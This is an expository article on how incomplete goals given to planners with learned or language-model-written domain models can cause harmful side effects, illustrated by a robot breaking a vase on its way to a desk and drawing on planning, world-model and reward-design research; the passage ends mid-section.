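# Specifying Goals for Planners Whose Models Are Learned

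## Planning models, goals and how models are learned

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out sequences of actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a planning model and a goal as inputs. The planning model, also called a domain model, describes the possible states of the world and what each action requires and changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds. The goal specifier is the person who states the goal.

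For most of the field's history, one person wrote both the model and the goal. Now programs can learn the model from data and language models can write it, so the person who specifies the goal may never have examined the model. The planner can then return a plan that reaches the stated goal exactly but also does something that person would have ruled out, had they thought of it. This can happen because of what the field counts as a goal, a definition that dates back to 1970.

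### States, actions and goals

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. It models the world as a set of logical statements, so it needs a way to handle the statements that an action doesn't change, a difficulty known as the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a special axiom for each of these, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot drives somewhere. STRIPS instead gives each action an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that may no longer be true, and it carries over everything else unchanged. This convention is called the frame assumption.

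Later versions of STRIPS replaced general logic with plain sets. In the definition that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), take from a standard textbook, a planning problem has four parts, (F, I, A, G):

- F is a finite set of fluents, statements about the world that are true or false in a state and that actions can change.
- I is the initial state, the subset of F that is true at the start.
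- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a).
- G, also a subset of F, is the goal.

A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and any fluent outside the set counts as false. Ten fluents therefore allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. An action is applicable in state s if s contains all of Pre(a), and its result is

(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

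which means: remove the deleted fluents, put in the added ones, keep the rest. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, whose final state contains G. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) has the same definition with one common extension, a second precondition list of fluents that must be false.

People seldom list fluents one at a time. They write predicates, which are templates with slots for objects, and the computer fills the slots. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot hand stacks blocks. The predicate holding(x) yields the fluent holding(A) for block A. Picking up A requires that A is clear, A is on the table and the hand is empty. The action deletes those three fluents and adds holding(A). A model's vocabulary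 is the set of predicates or fluents it uses to describe states. The actions and the goal can refer only to what is in this vocabulary.

A plan succeeds if and only if its final state contains G. If F has n fluents and G contains k of them, then 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different states satisfy the goal. The goal in the 1970 note was a logical formula rather than a set, but it was just as partial. "Push a box to place b" became the statement that some box is at b, which any box could satisfy, wherever the others ended up.

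This gives omission opposite meanings in actions and goals. A fluent missing from an action's add and delete lists keeps its value, while a fluent missing from the goal may end up true or false, with both outcomes equally acceptable. A person who asks a colleague to fetch a file usually expects everything else to be left as it is, but a STRIPS planner given the same goal may change any fluent the goal doesn't mention.

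A goal of this kind also places no condition on the states before the final one. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot planning, gives the example of a robot that must carry a book to a sofa while keeping out of a certain region. A condition on the final state can require that the book end up at the sofa, but not that the robot avoid the region on the way. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, can express both requirements, but classical planning does not use it.

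### The desk and the vase

A small example shows the whole mechanism. It adapts a case that Amodei and colleagues popularized in 2016, in which a moving robot knocks over a vase that nobody told it to avoid.

A robot must get to a desk. The model has three fluents: at-start, at-desk and vase-intact. Initially, the robot is at its start and the vase is whole, so I = {at-start, vase-intact}. One action takes the robot straight to the desk, through the vase. Two other actions form a detour. The first moves the robot to the side, where it is neither at the start nor at the desk, and the second moves it from there to the desk.

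| Action | Must be true | Must be false | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive-direct | at-start | – | at-desk | at-start, vase-intact |
| leave-by-side | at-start | – | – | at-start |
| reach-desk-from-side | – | at-start, at-desk | at-desk | – |

The goal is {at-desk}. Driving direct turns {at-start, vase-intact} into {at-desk}, which contains the goal, so this one-action plan is valid. The two-action detour passes through {vase-intact} and ends in {at-desk, vase-intact}, which also contains the goal. The vase survives the detour because neither action lists it. A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the direct one, and the robot breaks the vase.

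The model is accurate, including its prediction that the direct route destroys the vase, and the search was correct. The stated goal is incomplete because it leaves out part of what the person wants. If the goal had been {at-desk, vase-intact}, the final state of the direct route would have failed the test and the same planner would have returned the detour. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that carrying out the plan causes but the goal does not include. Side effects can also be harmless. Strictly, both plans have the side effect that the robot is no longer at its starting place.

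Suppose somebody writes a model for this one errand by hand. They need fluents for the robot's position, since the goal mentions the desk and the actions depend on where the robot is. Neither the goal nor any precondition depends on a vase, so F = {at-start, at-desk}. Driving direct requires at-start, deletes it and adds at-desk. Quartey describes symbolic models in general as representations of the objects and relationships that matter to a task. Klassen and colleagues observe that domains built by hand for specific tasks often lack the symbols to represent many side effects.

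In the smaller model, {at-desk} is the only reachable state that contains at-desk. The goal leaves nothing unspecified, because the model contains nothing else. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise call such a model and goal "in harmony" in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper also from 2022. This means that the goal picks out exactly the parts of the modelled state that the person wanted changed.

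This harmony does not protect a real vase. If one stands in the way, the robot drives through it under either model, and the smaller model does not even predict the damage. Writing a model by hand gives a different sort of protection. A person adds a vase fluent only if they have thought about vases, presumably because there is one in the room and it matters. The same person then writes the goal, so they either never needed to think about vases or thought about them in time to put vase-intact into G. It would be odd for one person to write both the three-fluent model and the one-fluent goal, but much less odd if the vocabulary came from somewhere else.

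### Where learned models come from

People learn models from data mainly because writing them by hand is slow. Kikaj and colleagues make the usual complaint that manual construction is costly, error-prone and difficult to scale. *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, 2016) already classified a range of systems that automate it. One of them, OBSERVER, learned from actions carried out on practice problems. It kept both a most specific and a most general version of each precondition, and obtained effects by comparing the states before and after an action.

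Current methods fall roughly into four groups. For the goal specifier, the difference that matters most between them is who chose the vocabulary.

#### Action descriptions from traces, in a vocabulary people supply

A trace is a record of actions and of the states before and after them. In the oldest and best-understood setting, people supply the predicates and the names of the actions, and the program fills in the preconditions and effects. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, let a robot collect its own traces during a short practice period. Their learner, OHCAM, goes beyond STRIPS by allowing conditional effects, which happen only in some circumstances, and quantified effects, which reach objects that are not parameters of the action. In their example, a robot wiping a plate makes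 it dirtier if the sponge is dirty, and knocks off a soda can if one is standing on the plate.

For each possible effect, OHCAM starts from three simple hypotheses: the action never has this effect, always makes the fluent true, or always makes it false. It adds conditions one at a time, and only where they could improve the score

L(h) = |C| log α + (FP + FN) log ε

Here |C| is the number of conditions in hypothesis h, FP counts the changes h predicted that did not occur, and FN counts the changes that occurred without h predicting them. Both logarithms are negative, so complexity and error each lower the score. A single contradictory observation makes a hypothesis less probable without eliminating it, which matters when sensors are noisy. The robot next tries the action for which the surviving hypotheses' predictions differ most. On six benchmark domains, planning with the resulting models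 solved substantially more tasks than planning with models from earlier methods, and the team also ran the system on a real robot arm.

The people who set up the problem chose the vocabulary. OHCAM can learn about the falling can because they supplied a predicate for one object being on another. Without that predicate, there would be no fluent to record the fall. Some learners in this group also have proofs that bound how wrong the learned model can be.

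Even when a planning model is learned from images, people may still choose its predicates. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) learn from sequences of images without action labels. But they supply the predicates and symbolic descriptions of the first and last state of each sequence, partly so that the learned states stay readable to people. Kikaj and colleagues also supply the predicates, and extend this kind of learning to images where something is missing, such as a gripper outside the camera's view.

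#### Vocabulary and actions both from images

In *STRIPS-WM*, Ajith and Chamzas (2026) also withhold the predicates from the learner. Each training example consists of an image, an action number, and the image that followed the action. The data do not specify what the objects are, where they are, or what each numbered action does.

The method has three stages. First, a neural network compresses each image into a code. It is trained to predict the next code from the current code and the action number, and to recover the action from the two codes, which discourages it from discarding whatever the action changed. Each distinct code becomes a node in a graph, and each recorded transition becomes an edge. Second, a constraint solver assigns each node a string of bits and each action a STRIPS description over those bits, so that the descriptions reproduce the edges. If an action never occurred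 at a node, that counts as provisional evidence that the action is not applicable there. Many solutions usually remain, and the solver ranks them by fewest mismatched transitions, then fewest exceptions to the provisional evidence, then fewest effects, then fewest preconditions. Third, a second network learns to infer the bits from a new image.

With real photographs of a table, 64 actions and 3,000 transitions, the first stage produced 111 nodes for 71 actual arrangements. The solver merged the nodes into exactly 71 states, described by 35 bits. Plans found in this model reached the true goal in every test, though on a larger simulated table success fell as plans grew longer.

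No person chose or named the 35 bits, which are whatever explained the recorded transitions most economically. The user therefore gives the goal as a picture of the desired outcome. The second network turns the picture into bits, and the planner searches for a state that matches all of them, so the goal specifies a value for every fluent. A photograph of the robot at the desk beside an unbroken vase would rule out the direct route, provided that one of the learned bits tracks the vase and somebody can produce the photograph before the robot has gone there. Latplan, an older system that Ajith and Chamzas use as their main comparison, also takes its goals as images, and Xi and colleagues call its internal states opaque.

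#### Models written by a language model

Most planners read problems written in PDDL, a standard language that splits each problem into two files. The domain file defines the predicates and actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A language model can write both files from an English description.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) comes with a benchmark, NL-pddlgym, which covers 23 domains. Each English description summarises the setting and lists the names of the actions, but deliberately leaves out the predicates. The language model has to invent these, and so chooses the vocabulary. It also translates the goal from English into a formal one. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), by contrast, the English input explains what some of the predicates mean, and the language model supplies the others.

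The *PDDLCoder* benchmark runs the plan produced from the generated files in a simulator and counts a success if every action was applicable and the final state satisfies the goal. It does not check whether the generated files mean the same as the originals, because many different vocabularies could serve equally well. This is a sensible way to find out whether the files work, but it is the same test STRIPS uses. A generated model whose plans reached the desk through the vase would therefore pass unless the benchmark's goal mentioned the vase.

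These vocabularies at least consist of words, so a person can read them. The goal specifier may not do so, however, and may be unable to tell from a predicate's name exactly when the language model's rules make the predicate true.

#### Neural world models that predict latent states

The remaining approach does not use fluents. One neural network turns an observation into a latent state, an internal code made of numbers or bits, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. One example is DINO-WM, a 2025 system by Zhou, Pan, LeCun and Pinto that builds on visual features from an existing network. Ajith and Chamzas group it with methods that plan using latent states without reconstructing images.

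They also built a simple planner of this type as a baseline, using the network from their own first stage. For each candidate action sequence, the model predicts one code after another, and the planner selects the sequence whose last code is closest to the code of the goal image. Actions have no preconditions, so the model predicts a successor even for actions the robot could not carry out. In their tests, the baseline got worse quickly as tasks grew longer. They tested only one small model on rearrangement tasks, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

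The goal is now a point, and plans are ranked by how near they come to it, rather than a condition that a state meets or fails. Training, not a hand-chosen vocabulary, determines which differences between scenes change the code and by how much. If a broken vase changes the code only slightly, the planner treats it as a slight miss and may accept it to get the robot a little closer to its position in the picture. The goal specifier cannot correct this by adding vase-intact to the goal, because the model has no such symbol.

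## The argument that learned models lead to incomplete goals

A latent state is an extreme case, because a person cannot name the vase in it at all. Klassen and colleagues argue more generally in their 2022 position paper that as planners come to rely on learned models, people may give them incomplete goals more often, and more of the resulting plans may do harm.

Klassen and colleagues wrote *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* for researchers in symbolic planning, which uses fluents. Those researchers had known since the early 1970s to monitor a plan as it runs, in case it fails because the model is inaccurate. But monitoring whether the goal is still within reach doesn't help when a plan goes exactly as predicted and breaks a vase on the way. Most work on side effects had come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Klassen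 and colleagues suggest that planning researchers may have overlooked side effects because their hand-built models so often had no symbols for them.

### From a learned model to a broken vase

The argument has five steps:

1. When somebody builds a model by hand and states the goal along with it, the two usually fit. The goal covers the parts of the modelled state that matter, and the actions have few effects beyond those the goal needs.
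2. Learning the model from data separates the two jobs. The person who states the goal no longer has to build the model.
3. That person therefore tends to know less about the model and to have thought less about the situation it describes. They may also have no training in planning, and expect the planner to interpret a goal as another person would.
4. People in this position leave more out of their goals.
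5. The planner may change whatever the goal omits, so more plans cause harmful side effects.

Only the last step follows from how planners work, and even then an incomplete goal does damage only if the planner picks a plan with the unwanted effect. If the vase stood on the detour, {at-desk} would be just as incomplete, but a planner looking for the shortest plan would leave the vase alone.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines this dependence exactly. Gᴴ is the goal a person states, and G* is the goal they have in mind. For a given model and initial state, the stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions reaches a state that contains Gᴴ but not G*. Here Gᴴ is {at-desk}, G* is {at-desk, vase-intact}, and drive-direct is such a sequence. If the model did not include that action, the same goal would not be misaligned, because every other way to the desk keeps the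 vase intact. How much a person can safely leave unsaid therefore depends on what the robot can do, so someone who doesn't know the model can't judge how much is safe to omit.

The other steps are claims about people. Klassen and colleagues support them with plausible cases and no data, and they word the conclusion cautiously.

### Six ways to leave out the vase

In each of the six cases, someone ends up with an incomplete goal. All six can arise in the desk-and-vase example, where the person wants the robot to be at the desk and the vase to be unbroken.

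Suppose the three-fluent model is accurate, and the person knows that it contains vase-intact and what that means, but doesn't think of the robot driving into the vase. They state the goal {at-desk}, and the robot takes the direct route. Klassen and colleagues think that building the model by hand might have prevented this. In this example it would have, because writing the delete list of drive-direct requires deciding whether driving direct breaks the vase.

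A person who does foresee the collision can still be wrong about what a symbol refers to. Suppose the direct route cracks the vase without shattering it, and the learned fluent labelled vase-intact becomes false only when the vase is in pieces. A person who asks for {at-desk, vase-intact} then gets the direct route and a cracked vase. The position paper gives the example of a predicate called small, which somebody might use without knowing how small an object has to be. Such confusion can also cause errors other than omission. If vase-intact became false whenever the vase moved a millimetre, the planner would reject plans that the person would have accepted.

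Or the person may not know that the fluent exists. They would want to protect the vase, but the model has hundreds of predicates, or 35 unnamed bits like those that Ajith and Chamzas's system learned from photographs, and they never find the one that tracks the vase. They state the goal as {at-desk}, even though the missing symbol would work if they used it.

Searching doesn't help if the model has no such fluent. In the two-fluent model, both routes end in {at-desk}, so no goal built from at-start and at-desk can distinguish them. The person could know everything about the room and the model and still have no direct way to state what they want. They could delete drive-direct, but that changes the model, not the goal. They could also supply the missing knowledge while the system is running, an option that *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021) investigates.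 Learned models do have such gaps. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns its planning model from real-world demonstrations, and missing actions or predicates accounted for 33.3% of its online planning failures. In those cases the model couldn't support the task itself. A missing vase fluent would not have been counted, since the robot would have reached the desk.

In another version the model has the fluent but gets the effects of the action wrong. Perhaps the vase never stood in the way while the robot gathered its data, so the learned drive-direct doesn't delete vase-intact. The person reads the model, sees that no action threatens the vase, and reasonably leaves it out of the goal. But putting it in would have made no difference. The model predicts that driving direct leads to

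({at-start, vase-intact} \ {at-start}) ∪ {at-desk} = {at-desk, vase-intact}

which satisfies the longer goal too, and the real vase breaks either way. Klassen and colleagues concede that the goal may not be the biggest problem here.

*Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces* (2019) reports that an older system, ARMS, learned a model of a freight domain in which loading a truck turns its location into an airport. The planner then flew aeroplanes to the city centre, and its plans solved none of the test problems. To avoid such errors, *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) aims for plans that are guaranteed to work, and accepts that the planner will sometimes find no plan where one exists. This guarantee covers only the fluents in the model, so it wouldn't protect a vase that the model leaves out.

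The last person knows about the vase, the fluent and the direct route, but still writes {at-desk}, because nobody would need to tell a colleague not to smash the vase. They don't know that leaving a fluent out of the goal lets the planner change it. Klassen and colleagues expect this mistake to become more common if learned models bring planning to untrained users. They also point to programs that translate everyday language into formal goals, because someone who types a request in English has more reason to expect it to be interpreted as a person would interpret it. Such a program can also get the goal wrong when the request was complete. In 13.3% of the online planning failures that *UniDomain* reports, the system had misinterpreted the task, for example by reversing the stacking order.

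| Situation | What the person lacks | Could a better-worded goal help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen effect | The thought that the robot might hit the vase | Yes, once they think of it | Showing them what the plan will change before the robot moves |
| Unclear symbol | Knowledge of when vase-intact counts as true | Only if some other fluent captures what they mean | Examples of states in which the fluent is true and false |
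| Unknown fluent | Knowledge that vase-intact exists | Yes, once they find it | A vocabulary they can read and search |
| Missing fluent | Any symbol for the vase | No, or only indirectly | A richer model, or a choice between several plans |
| Wrong prediction | A model that predicts the breakage | No | More data, more cautious learning, monitoring during execution |
| Expected common sense | Knowledge that omission means permission | Yes, if they spell everything out | A planner that avoids changes nobody asked for |

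In five of the six situations, the person writes the same goal, {at-desk}. Somebody who sees only the goal can't tell what went wrong, and may well choose a remedy that does nothing. For example, reminding people to be thorough could help a person who hasn't thought of the vase, but not a person whose model has no fluent for it.

A missing fluent and a wrong prediction are defects of the model. In both cases the goal fails to protect the vase, but so would any other goal. The claim that learned models lead people to state worse goals therefore depends on the remaining rows of the table, where a better goal may be available but the person doesn't write it.

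### What a larger vocabulary makes visible

In their talk at the workshop in June 2022, Klassen and colleagues presented learned models as a research opportunity as well as a threat. When a planner has the three-fluent model and the goal {at-desk}, the initial state contains vase-intact and the predicted final state of the direct route doesn't. A program can detect this before the robot moves by comparing the two states. It can then look for a plan that changes less, or ask the person whether the vase matters. The comparison can't detect the change with the two-fluent model, which omits vase-intact.

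Incomplete goals can therefore become more common without more vases being broken. The goal {at-desk} is complete relative to the two-fluent model but incomplete relative to the three-fluent model, because it doesn't specify the state of the vase. If planners moved from small hand-built models to large learned ones and people kept stating the same goals, more of those goals would count as incomplete, but no more vases would be at risk. Some of the increase that the argument predicts would be of this harmless kind. The worrying part is the claim that people with learned models will also think less about the situation, or know less about the model, than they otherwise would.

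The opportunity depends on learners keeping fluents that nobody's goal mentions. Klassen and colleagues expect some future models to be general-purpose, with very large vocabularies, and they urge researchers to learn more of an action's effects than any one objective requires. Learning from data doesn't guarantee this. Ajith and Chamzas's solver looks for a compact description of the transitions it is given, and if the vase stayed whole in every photograph, the description wouldn't need a bit for its condition. Klassen and colleagues did get planners to avoid side effects in experiments, but they had built the models by hand to include the relevant fluents. The experiments therefore show what an algorithm can do with a suitable vocabulary, but not whether a learner would produce one.

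### Do hand-built models fit their goals?

A model and a goal can fit each other simply because both omit the same things, and hand-built models omit a great deal. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) notes that a complete and correct model takes a lot of work to write because modellers make errors and have gaps in their knowledge. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, show that simple ways of abstracting a real problem into a language like STRIPS can produce a model with no solution, or one whose solutions are wrong in the real world.

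Some benchmark designers acknowledge this problem. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) discusses the models that researchers wrote for the fourth International Planning Competition. According to the paper, the airport model comes very close to physical reality but cannot represent the real criterion for a good plan. Another model, for restoring power after a fault, left out uncertainty and numerical optimization, which made it unsuitable for practical use.

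The better defence of the premise is that these modellers knew what they had left out. Someone who writes a model has at least a rough idea of what it omits, and can allow for that when stating a goal or deciding whether to trust a plan. They don't have this advantage with omissions they never noticed.

It's less clear that a common origin would keep the goal matched to the model if the model were large. Reinforcement learning offers a comparison, because a physics simulator tracks positions and forces that the person who wrote the objective may not have considered. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines simulated robots in environments that come with a reference reward, a formula that scores how well the robot does its task. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a test suite for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned controllers earned more than 75% of the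 reference reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand that scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. In a care setting, a simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

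The only two raters were both authors, so their judgments of naturalness deserve some caution, though the force doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Rewards also differ from planning goals. But in these cases the objective was supplied with the environment and still left out things that people care about. This suggests that goals and models used to fit together in planning in good part because the models were small, and perhaps less because one person wrote both.

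### Learning or the division of labour?

When Klassen and colleagues explain why a situation would be less likely with a hand-built model, they imagine that the goal specifier designed the model or its vocabulary. But someone else may have built the model by hand. A company could buy a handwritten PDDL domain file from a contractor and have its own staff write the goals. The staff would be in much the same position as people with a learned model, because they might not know every predicate or what each one means, and they would have had no reason to think through the effects of each action. Mechergui and Sreedharan trace misstated goals to differences between what a person believes about the robot and what the robot's model contains, and those differences can arise however the model was made.

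Learning can also happen without the division of labour. In *Incremental Domain Model Acquisition with a Human in the Loop*, Lindsay and Petrick begin with an empty model and an expert who knows the domain. In each round, the expert sets a problem, including its goal, and the system builds the best model it can and proposes a plan. The expert marks the step at which the plan fails or suggests another plan, and the system revises its model. Lindsay and Petrick remark that researchers have commonly treated learning as an isolated step before planning, whereas their system alternates between the two.

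An expert in this arrangement could notice that the direct route goes through the vase. But the goals are still partial, because the expert constrains only the objects they have a goal for. If the expert marked the route as a failure because of the vase, the system would treat this evidence about what the expert wants as evidence about which actions are possible.

So learning explains less about why goals are incomplete than two other conditions do together. One person builds the model and another states the goal, and the model is rich enough to contain unwanted effects. Learning does make this division of labour more likely, since much of its purpose is to save people from modelling by hand. It can also leave nobody to ask what a term means. The buyer of a handwritten model can ask the contractor what "small" means, but nobody decided the meaning of a bit that a constraint solver introduced.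 The argument is therefore strongest for systems that learn their own vocabulary. It is weaker where a person supplies the predicates, a program only fills in the preconditions and effects, and the same person then states the goal.

### Evidence about how people state goals

No published study appears to have measured how often people give planners incomplete goals, or compared people who built a model with people who received one. The position paper includes no such figures. A few studies address related questions.

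The closest evidence comes from *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024), which evaluates Polaris, a tablet program for instructing a robot. Users draw a series of checkpoints and choose the predicates they want to be true at each one. An off-the-shelf planner works out the actions, using a PDDL model that comes with the system. In the study, 32 participants from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory each had ten minutes to program a robot to bring them a dirty cup and plate, and to put both in a cupboard after the participant had washed them. The researchers counted four objectives: each dish clean, and each dish in the cupboard. Only 14 participants wrote a program that could achieve at least three of the four.

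A participant could forget to tell the robot to wait until the dishes were on the drying rack. The robot would then expect a dish on the countertop, fail to see it there, and stop. The participant wanted that condition and the language could express it, but the participant left it out of the program. Seventeen participants could also inspect the robot's plan in advance. The eight who used this feature as intended averaged 3.6 out of four objectives, while the four who ignored it averaged 0.75, although better programmers may simply have used it more.

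The study shows that people can do badly at stating goals over a model that somebody else wrote. No participant wrote a model, so the study can't show that doing so would have helped. The score also covers only what the robot was supposed to achieve, so a participant would have lost no points if the robot had scratched the cupboard door while putting the plate away.

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that people naturally plan in terms of goals and subgoals, so they expect people to find goals much easier to specify than rewards. The interviews after the Polaris study cast some doubt on this. Porfirio and colleagues cite three participants to support the view that goal predicates are hard to reason about and that a sequence of actions may be more intuitive.

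Rewards seem to be hard to design even for specialists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 experts in reinforcement learning design rewards for a small grid world. The agent should spend as much time as possible without hunger, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. A reward consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote rewards under which the best behaviour departs significantly from what they intended. They tended to rate each situation on its own, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is too high, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

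A classical goal doesn't add anything up, so this mistake has no counterpart in planning. It still shows, more modestly, that people can misstate what they want even in a tiny world with no learned model to confuse them.

User studies in planning have also looked at a later stage of the process. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, studied explanations of the trade-offs between properties people might want in a plan. Users can ask why a plan lacks a property, but only if they have thought of that property.

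A direct test of the argument would give two groups the same task. One group would write the model, and the other would receive a learned model with a similar vocabulary. Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants what they had wanted and count how many of the goals they had stated were misaligned in Mechergui and Sreedharan's sense. A third group, given a model handwritten by someone else, would separate the effect of learning from the effect of not having written the model.

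### The call for safety benchmarks

Standard benchmarks give planning researchers little reason to study incomplete goals. Klassen and colleagues point out that benchmarks like those of the International Planning Competition assume that the state description is complete and that the goal covers everything anyone wants, so the direct route to the desk counts as the best plan. They proposed that the field develop its own safety benchmarks, as reinforcement learning had done in 2017 with *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments by Leike and colleagues. In their talk, Klassen and colleagues also raised the possibility of competitions.

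In a later evaluation, Mechergui and Sreedharan took 25 problems from five competition domains, deleted a random predicate from each goal, and counted how many questions about the full goal their algorithm had to ask before it could settle on a plan. Safety benchmarks need such goals, which are incomplete but have a full version on record. However, the missing predicate is always part of the competition's task, such as one block standing on another. Random deletion can't produce a goal that omits a vase if no competition goal ever mentioned one, and nothing suggests that people forget things at random.

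Other tests, such as the PDDLCoder benchmark from 2026, keep the old assumption in full. To detect the broken vase, a benchmark would need, for each problem, a short goal for the planner and a longer one available only to the scoring program. It would also need a model with enough fluents to express the longer goal.

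## What a learned model leaves out or predicts wrongly

Two of the six situations in the previous section, the missing fluent and the wrong prediction, are faults in the model, so rewording the goal doesn't fix them.

Machines already in use have both faults. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) assume that every model of a complicated setting is incomplete, whether people wrote it or a program learned it. They say a model may leave out a side effect because developers can't foresee every effect, because machines end up in places unlike those where developers tested them, or because people differ in what they mind. A self-driving car whose model doesn't include splashing soaks pedestrians when it drives fast through a puddle. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped in front of seagulls that stood in the street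 and wouldn't move. The cars' model lacked the fact that edging forward would startle the birds, which developers later added. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this case to show that side effects can occur even when the objective is right, since everyone wanted the cars to avoid hitting things.

### Two situations, one model state

A short proof shows that a missing fluent limits every possible goal. Let W be the set of all possible world states, described in full detail. The model represents each world state w by a single model state φ(w), which records only what the vocabulary covers. A goal specifies a set Γ of acceptable model states, so w satisfies the goal exactly when φ(w) is in Γ.

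Suppose the model merges two world states w₁ and w₂, which means that φ(w₁) = φ(w₂). Then for any goal Γ, φ(w₁) belongs to Γ if and only if φ(w₂) does, so either both world states satisfy the goal or neither does.

The two-fluent model of the desk errand uses the same state, {at-desk}, for a robot at the desk whether the vase beside it is whole or broken. The model has four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets Γ. Eight of them contain {at-desk}, so the robot satisfies the goal in that state even if the vase is broken. The other eight omit {at-desk}, so the robot can no longer satisfy the goal by going to the desk, even if the vase is whole.

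A goal cannot distinguish two situations with the same φ(w), whether it is a list of fluents, a logical formula with "or" and "not", or a numerical score, because all three take φ(w) as their input. A person can therefore express a wish exactly only if it never requires treating two such situations differently.

Neural world models seldom give two images exactly the same code. For planners that rank plans by distance to a goal code g, though, a similar limit follows from the triangle inequality:

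| ‖z₁ − g‖ − ‖z₂ − g‖ | ≤ ‖z₁ − z₂‖

Here z₁ is the code of the scene with the whole vase, and z₂ is the code of the scene with the broken vase. If the two codes are 0.01 apart, the broken scene can score at most 0.01 worse than the whole one, whatever goal picture is used.

Some merging is necessary, because a model that kept every detail would be useless for planning. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a latent state should keep what its purpose needs and discard what interferes with it. Kim also restates the known result that a latent state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lose distinctions that matter for choosing actions. Kim's advice works best when the designer knows the purpose during training. Someone who specifies a goal later and cares about vases has a purpose that nobody trained the model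 for, which supports the advice of Klassen and colleagues to learn more than any one objective requires.

### Getting round a missing fluent

The proof leaves the person one option, which is to constrain something that the model does represent and that correlates with what they care about. For example, if the model tracks the robot's position and the person knows where the vase stands, they can mark a forbidden area around it.

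This condition applies to the whole journey, so the person can't write it directly as a classical goal. Instead, they add a fluent to the model, zone-unentered, which is true at the start. Every action that takes the robot into the area deletes this fluent, and no action adds it back. The goal {at-desk, zone-unentered} then rules out the direct route, much as {at-desk, vase-intact} did in the three-fluent model.

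The model still can't distinguish a whole vase from a broken one. The forbidden area works only if the vase stays whole in every real journey that avoids it. The person has to know this from knowing the room, because the planner can't check it.

Keeping the robot out of a marked area no longer protects the vase if somebody moves the vase after the area is marked. It also fails if the robot carries a long pole and the model tracks only the robot's base, because the pole can knock the vase off its stand while the base stays outside the area. A marked area can also rule out safe plans. If it covers the only way to the desk, the planner finds no plan, even though the robot could have squeezed past without touching anything. And a person who never thought of the vase won't mark an area at all.

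Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two other approaches that work without a representation of the damage. In one, a person or some other source reports that an action did harm, and how badly, and the system adds a matching penalty to its model. It then looks for behaviour that reduces the penalty, within a fixed allowance for doing the main task less well. In the two-fluent model, a penalty on drive-direct would be enough to make the robot take the detour, if the allowance covered one extra action. But the penalty would be the same whether the vase stood in the way or in a cupboard, because the model doesn't distinguish those situations. The first few vases would also have to break before anyone could give feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues don't recommend the method for safety-critical harms, because it gives the task priority over avoiding harm.

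In the other approach, environment shaping, a person moves the vase and the robot plans as before. This requires someone who can rearrange the room, and it suits robots whose behaviour stays fairly constant. If the robot's model changes often, its new route may go past the vase's new place. A more thorough remedy, discussed in a later section, is to add the missing concept to the model with a person's help.

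### A latent state without the objects

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give goals in words to a neural world model called LeWM, and their attempt showed how much a trained model can leave out. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a design that predicts latent states instead of images.

Like other neural world models, LeWM has an encoder, which turns each image into a latent state, and a predictor. Training reduces the gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. The encoder could eliminate this gap by giving every image the same latent state, so a second term in the training objective forces the latent states to spread out. That term doesn't determine which features of the scene the latent states vary with.

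To plan, the system samples 200 action sequences, predicts the latent states along each one, and keeps the 20 sequences whose latent states are closest on average to that of a goal picture. It then samples new sequences around those and repeats this 20 times.

#### The test and the failure

LeWM does well on PushT, a standard test in which a simulated pusher moves one large T-shaped block to a target. PushT has too few objects for language to matter, so Strohm and colleagues built SLIM. Each SLIM scene is a view from above of a small disc-shaped pusher, a few small coloured objects and two coloured zones. Every scene comes with a goal picture and a matching sentence, such as an instruction to push the purple object to the blue zone.

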